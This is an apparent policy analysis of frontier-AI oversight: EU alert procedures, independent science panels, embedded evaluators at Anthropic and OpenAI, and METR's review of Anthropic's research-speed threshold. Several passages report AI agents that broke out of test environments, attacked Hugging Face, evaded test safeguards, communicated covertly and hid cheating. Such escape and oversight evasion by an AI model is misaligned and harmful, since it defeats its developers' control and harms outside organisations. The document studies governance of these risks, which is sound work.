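The obligations in the table are almost all procedural. The law does not require the Commission to restrict a model at any stage, however serious the alert. Depending on its willingness to act, the Commission could restrict a model soon after an alert or close the same alert after two weeks.

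Suppose Halden's evaluator gives her results to a panel member on the day she finishes, six weeks before the planned release. The member takes two weeks to draft an alert, and the panel takes one week to vote. The AI Office uses its full two weeks and then sends Halden a request for information with four weeks to reply. Halden's answer arrives in week nine, three weeks after it has released the model, even though everyone has worked reasonably fast. The Commission could informally ask Halden to wait, but the chief executive would again decide whether to do so.

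### How the EU has used these powers

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of the requests concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that others went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

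OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss these and other incidents. The panel then contributed questions for new requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had changed since.

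The panel had probably not issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting describes its work but doesn't mention an alert. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The panel could still have issued an alert without the public knowing. Its secretariat must publish members' names, the rules of procedure and most opinions and recommendations, but alerts are not on that list, and members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

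The panel influenced the October requests without issuing an alert. This informal route may prove more common, because sending the AI Office a good question is quicker than winning the 31 votes needed for an alert. However, the AI Office can ignore a question indefinitely, while an alert requires it to make a decision.

It is also unclear whether these powers extend to unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the incidents as an early test of this question, because the models had escaped from testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's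 sources argued that an escape could show a failure in the company's assessment of risks during internal research.

Neither argument helps much with Halden before its release date. Its model has not escaped, and Halden could tell the Commission that the trial is part of testing. Even if the panel had reason to suspect a serious danger and the AI Office agreed, the Commission's power to restrict the model could still be in dispute until customers were using it.

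### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how a provider can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to running its own tests. It can do without outsiders if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account. This exception could matter because few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with weapons, and several companies may want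 the same team at the same time.

The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask for expert advice on embedded evaluations. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight.

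Under the Code, a company must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's compliance with it. The Code's examples include a major change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a material change in a model's abilities or in the effectiveness of its safeguards.

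Those examples do not include warnings from outsiders. Under the Code, such a warning does not automatically trigger a reassessment, but it counts as evidence and can supply the grounds for one. If the Scientific Panel sent Halden a letter describing how novices had used its model to complete dangerous steps, Halden would struggle to claim that it had no reason to think the model's abilities had changed. If the panel wrote only that models in general were improving, Halden could reasonably wait for its annual review. Halden makes this judgement first, and the AI Office can challenge it later.

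The Code also requires each signatory to state in its framework whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process. A signatory could say that outside input has no influence, though publishing that answer would be awkward. This clause is the closest the Code comes to requiring developers to consider outside warnings in their decisions, and regulators could use it to ask a developer what it would do with a qualified alert.

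The Code does more to ensure that a warning has a recipient. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities for systemic risk that a provider must assign: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works. The provider's framework must describe who holds each responsibility, and those people must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 did not make clear to outsiders whom to contact. If a framework followed the Code properly, the panel could at least find out who owned the risk.

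### Panels that summarise the science

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The General Assembly asked the panel for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance.

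The International AI Safety Report has a similar purpose and a longer history. More than 100 experts, led by Bengio, contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content. They describe where researchers disagree, and they do not recommend policies.

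Neither panel can give developers orders, because the governments that set them up gave them no authority over companies. They also lack much of the evidence they would need to justify an order. For example, the February report noted that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report could include this because the companies had announced it.

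The UN panel has nonetheless commented on a named company's models. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, about two months after OpenAI had disclosed its role. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief concluded that the agents had got around the safeguards on their test, coordinated through a tool not meant for communication, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hidden attempts to cheat. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

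The brief was faster and more specific than an annual report, and the panel's experts wrote that the traditional approach to safeguards was "unravelling". But they did not conclude that a particular OpenAI model had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds, and no company had to reply. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the brief and noted a call for countries to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds. If countries created this institution, it could receive the panel's warnings, giving the panel the kind of recipient that the EU panel already has.

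### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes the central difficulty for all these bodies as an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can change quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a danger may appear before anyone has prepared for it.

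The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the action it is meant to support. Suppose that delaying Halden's release by a month would cost €10 million and, if the model is dangerous, prevent €1 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile on average if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. If Halden instead had to abandon the model permanently, at a cost of €500 million, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. A panel that put the chance at 10 per cent would therefore have a good argument for the delay but a poor one for abandoning the model.

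Nobody knows the real figures for a frontier model, and the harm might be much larger than €1 billion. A month's delay also achieves little unless Halden uses it to run a better trial. Still, the calculation shows why the proof required should depend on the response, with near-certainty for a permanent ban and much less for a few weeks of further testing.

The AI Act partly follows this principle. Reason to suspect a risk is enough for an alert, which can lead to questions and tests. The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern, based on an evaluation, before it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk. The weakness is that each stage takes time, and a provider can keep selling the model while the Commission collects the evidence to justify a stronger measure, unless the Commission decides that an immediate restriction is necessary and appropriate.

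### Which warnings could trigger escalation

Of these outputs, only a qualified alert is clearly specific enough to trigger escalation inside a developer. It identifies the provider, gives facts and reasons, and is issued at a definite moment, when the thirty-first member supports it. A framework could require the chief executive to meet the safety team within a day of receiving one. Requiring developers to stop training automatically after an alert would be unwise, because the panel needs only a suspicion to issue one and most of its members may not have seen the confidential evidence.

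Using the alert this way has a practical problem, because the developer might never receive it. The panel sends alerts to the AI Office, and neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation requires anyone to pass them on. Halden could first learn of the concern weeks later, from a request for information. That request would be a more reliable trigger in one respect, since it comes with a deadline and a legal duty to reply. But about ten companies received safety requests in August as part of the Commission's first round of enforcement, and a developer that held an emergency meeting over every request would soon stop treating the meetings as urgent. The Commission could solve this by saying when a request follows an alert and attaching the panel's reasons, with any secrets removed.

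The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack came too late to help contain it, but another developer could have used the brief to start a review of whether its own agents had a similar tool through which they might communicate. The International AI Safety Report is even less suited to escalation because it covers the whole field and does not specify which company should act. It could inform a developer's annual review of its framework, for instance by showing that a threshold written two years earlier no longer matches what researchers know about biological risks.

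Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so if all three warned of the same danger, a developer should not count that as three independent opinions. It would learn more from a new test result than from a third report that relied on the same studies.

### Should panels stay out of policy?

The best reason for the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report to avoid policy advice is that governments that disagree about regulation may still accept a common account of the facts. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but their expertise does not settle how much risk a society should accept in return for better medicines or faster economic growth. If a panel called for a ban, a company could also easily dismiss the panel's evidence as campaigning.

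That separation is hard to maintain in public. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after the UN panel's brief, Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks, and that he called for governments to license frontier AI. He is entitled to his own opinion, and the people who understand a danger best often have the strongest views about preventing it. But an official who opposed licensing could now treat the brief as part of the argument for it, even though the panel had no mandate to recommend licensing.

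Neutrality has a drawback, because a government can praise a report and then do nothing if the report recommends no specific action. The panels' judgements also involve values. A panel that describes safeguards as unravelling has already decided that the remaining protection is not good enough. Expert bodies can be more direct without losing their official role. For example, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the Commission, as the Scientific Panel does, and its remit includes policy recommendations, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

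Neutrality makes sense for a panel whose main task is to establish facts that rival governments can agree on, but it should not excuse vagueness. A panel can state that a named model has a one-in-ten chance of having crossed a particular threshold without advising anyone to withdraw it, and this would be far more useful to a regulator than a paragraph about growing risks. The EU panel's design comes closest to this, since its members judge the danger and the Commission decides how to respond. But its alerts will have little force if the Commission can close them without explanation.

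## What evaluators inside companies may see, report and publish

Embedded evaluators can get much better access to a developer's evidence than a government panel can, but they have no legal power over the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host some in late 2026. Anthropic gave one team access much like that of its own risk staff and gave up any veto over the team's conclusions. OpenAI gave four organisations narrower assignments and kept more control over whom they may speak to. Neither company has announced that evaluators can demand an answer to a finding, take it to the board or stop a training run. Whether the contracts contain such rights is unconfirmed.

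The argument for letting evaluators inside is that tests on a finished model come too late and miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before any final version of the model existed. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy. Halden's evaluator ran a trial that showed the model helped novices, but the trial could not show her whether anyone at Halden was watching what the model did overnight.

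### Anthropic's terms

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share it, with internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, the dangers of a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

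METR may publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two organisations fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms do not apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

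SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has therefore given its weakest publication rights to the evaluator checking one of the most dangerous abilities a model could have. This is defensible because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker. But the power to approve publication is much broader than a right to remove dangerous details, because Anthropic could also use it to hold back a conclusion. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

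The third evaluator is Accenture, a consulting company. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models, try to break their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says this work is at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would also have "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November provide less access. They cover Apollo Research, METR and two AI research laboratories, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assignment, evaluators can see internal resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

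Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
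- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims make a finding hard to dismiss. A single confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim, but OpenAI has not announced what it would then do with the model. The four claims also limit the search, because Apollo's job does not include looking for dangers outside them.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose its priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying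 the same questions. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training. It has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may well be useful, but a company that helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge afterwards whether the run was safe.

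The main terms are as follows.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, except customer data, legal material and architecture | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
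| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, attacks on safeguards and model behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | The largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring under a preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, records of model behaviour and monitoring records from that run | After redaction |
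| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, after redaction |

### Whom an evaluator can alert

METR's team at Anthropic can talk to staff fairly freely, so if it had urgent news, it could at least tell the people who assess risk. OpenAI restricts Apollo's conversations more tightly. It selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

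Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list and that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

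A restricted contact list can work for a four-month study with a settled plan, but it works badly when something unexpected happens, such as an agent attacking an outside server. The approved researchers may not have the authority to stop the agent, and an evaluator who cannot read the company's messages may not know who does. Neither company has announced an emergency contact for evaluators or a deadline for answering them.

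This omission came despite published advice. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended clear escalation mechanisms, continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every quarter. Nine days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Apollo then accepted an assignment with no announced rule about how its findings will affect those decisions. It may have judged that a limited pilot was more likely than a refusal to lead to better terms.

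### What readers learn about redactions

On 14 October METR published its own rules for risk assessments. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. At the top of its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, METR states that it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

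A published report needs to disclose both that the company redacted material and that the evaluator's conclusion depends on it. Suppose Halden's evaluator runs four tests, of which three suggest that the model is dangerous and one suggests that it is safe. She concludes that it is probably dangerous. Halden removes the three alarming results because they reveal how the company trained the model. Readers now see her conclusion alongside only the test that suggests the model is safe, and might reasonably decide that she is incompetent. If the report says only that Halden made redactions, readers know that something is missing, but it might be the name of a server. If the report also says that the conclusion depends on the missing material, they know that they can't judge the strength of the case from the remaining evidence and have to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

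Trust is still a weak basis for a safety standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. Without the accepted tests that auditors use in mature fields, evaluators have to rely on judgement, and other researchers can find its mistakes only if they can see the evidence. Under METR's rule, those researchers learn where evidence is missing but still can't see it.

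Apollo has similar protection at OpenAI. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limit will be hard to enforce, because a description of what went wrong in a training run may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk. OpenAI could then give a legitimate reason for removing it even if it mainly objected to the finding.

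Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as the monitor's logs. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's faulty memory. But if OpenAI declined to confirm the claim and Apollo had no independent evidence, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, without revealing that the missing fact concerned a monitor.

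These terms are still better than those evaluators accepted a few months earlier. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. An approval requirement can change a report without leaving a trace, because an evaluator may soften a sentence it expects the company to object to.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

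OpenAI tried out embedded evaluation before it signed the November agreements. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, CNA reported. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the systems OpenAI used to monitor and restrict its AI agents.

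OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a subject is missing because the researchers found nothing or because OpenAI removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

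OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Some delay and secrecy made sense because publishing an unpatched weakness would invite an attack. But once a company has fixed a problem, an evaluator can check the fix without revealing how the weakness worked, and a sentence confirming such a check would have made OpenAI's assurance much more valuable. The assurance also did not cover any weaknesses outside the production safeguards.

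Of these arrangements, the pilot is the clearest example of an adverse finding that had a consequence. OpenAI received reports of specific faults and says it fixed those in its production safeguards. It had good reason to make these repairs, which also protected OpenAI and did not require it to cancel a product. The example is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a finding that it should not release a model at all.

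### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Clubic adds that they should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit this description well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

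A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. The concern applies to Accenture even if nobody there intends to be lenient, because it earns money when businesses adopt Anthropic's products, and a report that those products are unsafe could reduce that income. Accenture is a large consultancy and depends far less on any one client than a small specialist would, so Anthropic's fee for the evaluation may matter little to it. The joint business is the harder problem, because Accenture would still have a stake in Anthropic's sales even if it used separate staff and charged a fixed fee for the evaluation.

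METR avoids part of this difficulty. It says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It still needs their permission to do the work, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. How OpenAI's four assessors fund their work is unconfirmed.

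The companies also choose who examines them, and Mother Jones found that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Some vetting is hard to avoid when evaluators will see valuable secrets, but it threatens their independence if the company can also reject people who have criticised it. Publishing the grounds for rejection would help to distinguish security vetting from the exclusion of critics.

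Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, which restricts its members' contracts with AI providers. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission thinks Apollo's agreement with OpenAI breaks those restrictions. Few people can do this work, so the same people are likely to work with both the regulator and the companies it regulates.

The scarcity also shows in the size of the teams. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, while the summer pilot involved two. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. A small team can show that a particular problem exists, but it has much more difficulty showing that a company has no others, which limits how much reassurance a clean report from six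 people can give.

### The companies' fear of leaks

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, NDTV reported. They had some reason to worry, since an evaluator might learn why one company's models are improving so quickly and then spend the next month at its main competitor. METR (2026) also disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

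Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up the right to publish. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. During the OpenAI pilot, the devices stayed on site, so a break-in at METR's offices could not have exposed the files stored on them. People still remember what they have seen, which is presumably why Anthropic still keeps its architecture from METR. But a company can protect its architecture with a narrow redaction, without needing control over whether the evaluator calls the model dangerous.

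### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

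Balesni gave a similar account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang feared that colleagues would conclude they too could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

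OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as well as a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

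Nobody outside the company can tell from this evidence whether OpenAI had a good reason that it cannot discuss or used a pretext, as the researchers say. Either way, an engineer at OpenAI now has reason to hesitate before telling an assessor something awkward. The approved contact list that critics dislike could help if it assures the people on it that they may speak freely, but it doesn't help an engineer who is not on the list and has noticed something that those people missed.

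The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. They could write directly to the board because they were free to publish the letter themselves. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments five weeks later, Korbak said that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" and that the company was quietly retreating from it.

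### Whether an adverse finding has any consequence

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR is independent and has no such power. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could publish the conclusion and hope that customers, legislators or Anthropic's executives responded. SecureBio could not count on being able to publish without Anthropic's consent.

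The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not fill this gap. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Such a committee would be a natural place for evaluators to send warnings, but it is unconfirmed whether the accord gives them access to it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

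OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord but says they fall short of Altman's September pledge. Both can be true because the accord's promise to use outside assessors is much easier to keep than a promise to treat them like employees.

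State law could impose firmer duties. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. It is unconfirmed whether California has since added such a duty, what Illinois requires, and whether an unfavorable audit in either state would require a developer to act.

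A state can still act on evidence without an audit law. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An evaluator's published report could become evidence in such a case, which gives a developer reason to take an adverse finding seriously and its lawyers reason to want more redactions.

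## METR's 2026 finding on Anthropic's research-speed threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded in November that AI had plausibly done so by mid-July. The two organisations agreed on many of the facts, and both thought the risk from the July models was low. They disagreed about whether those models had met the research-speed threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

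### What the threshold measures

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the August Risk Report, quotes the policy's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

That wording is ambiguous. Progress could mean higher test scores or more useful discoveries, which need not rise together. The "pre-AI-assisted" period has no obvious end, because programmers were getting some help from chatbots well before AI could do much research. A company could also double its pace by buying more computers, which would have little to do with AI improving AI. In August Anthropic compared its speed with how fast it would be going without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*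 (2026). That comparison counts only the speed-up caused by AI.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does more of the work on its successor.) These safeguards fit the danger, since a stolen model could speed up the thief's research too, and a model that does much of the research has more opportunities to tamper with the next one. Crossing the threshold also activates Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development and can require an outside review.

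### The May review

METR began checking Anthropic's risk arguments in October 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by AI models. In March 2026, it reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It published both reviews and advised readers to rely on the first, which covered the version METR originally received.

METR addressed research speed on 8 May. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to measure the limits of its abilities. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

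METR considered the survey weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered no, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed without making that result very surprising.

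METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key area of research. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. This is worrying because a model that Anthropic uses only internally has no public record to make up for a weak argument.

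In its review, METR also pointed out that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could automate research completely, even though AI could speed research up substantially before it reached that stage. This gap mattered more by November. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and measurements that would show a change earlier.

### Anthropic's August judgement

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report disclosed Model 2, an unreleased internal model that Anthropic had no plans to sell. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judged that it did so with "noticeably less conviction", partly because Anthropic's best tests had saturated.

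According to the public text, Anthropic was below the threshold. Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to the company's main software, and AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The company's chart showed its models' abilities growing faster than a straight line would predict.

A METR researcher had already calculated on 8 July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher (Kwa, 2026). Kwa based this on Anthropic's disclosure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, the company's overall pace might not have doubled, because a researcher who writes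 code faster may still have to wait for computing time to test an idea.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who later responded to the findings, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He described the project as separate from Anthropic's agreement that autumn to host embedded evaluators.

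Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes much of METR's account of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 important staff members. METR and Anthropic agreed on the scope of the interviews in advance and excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data.

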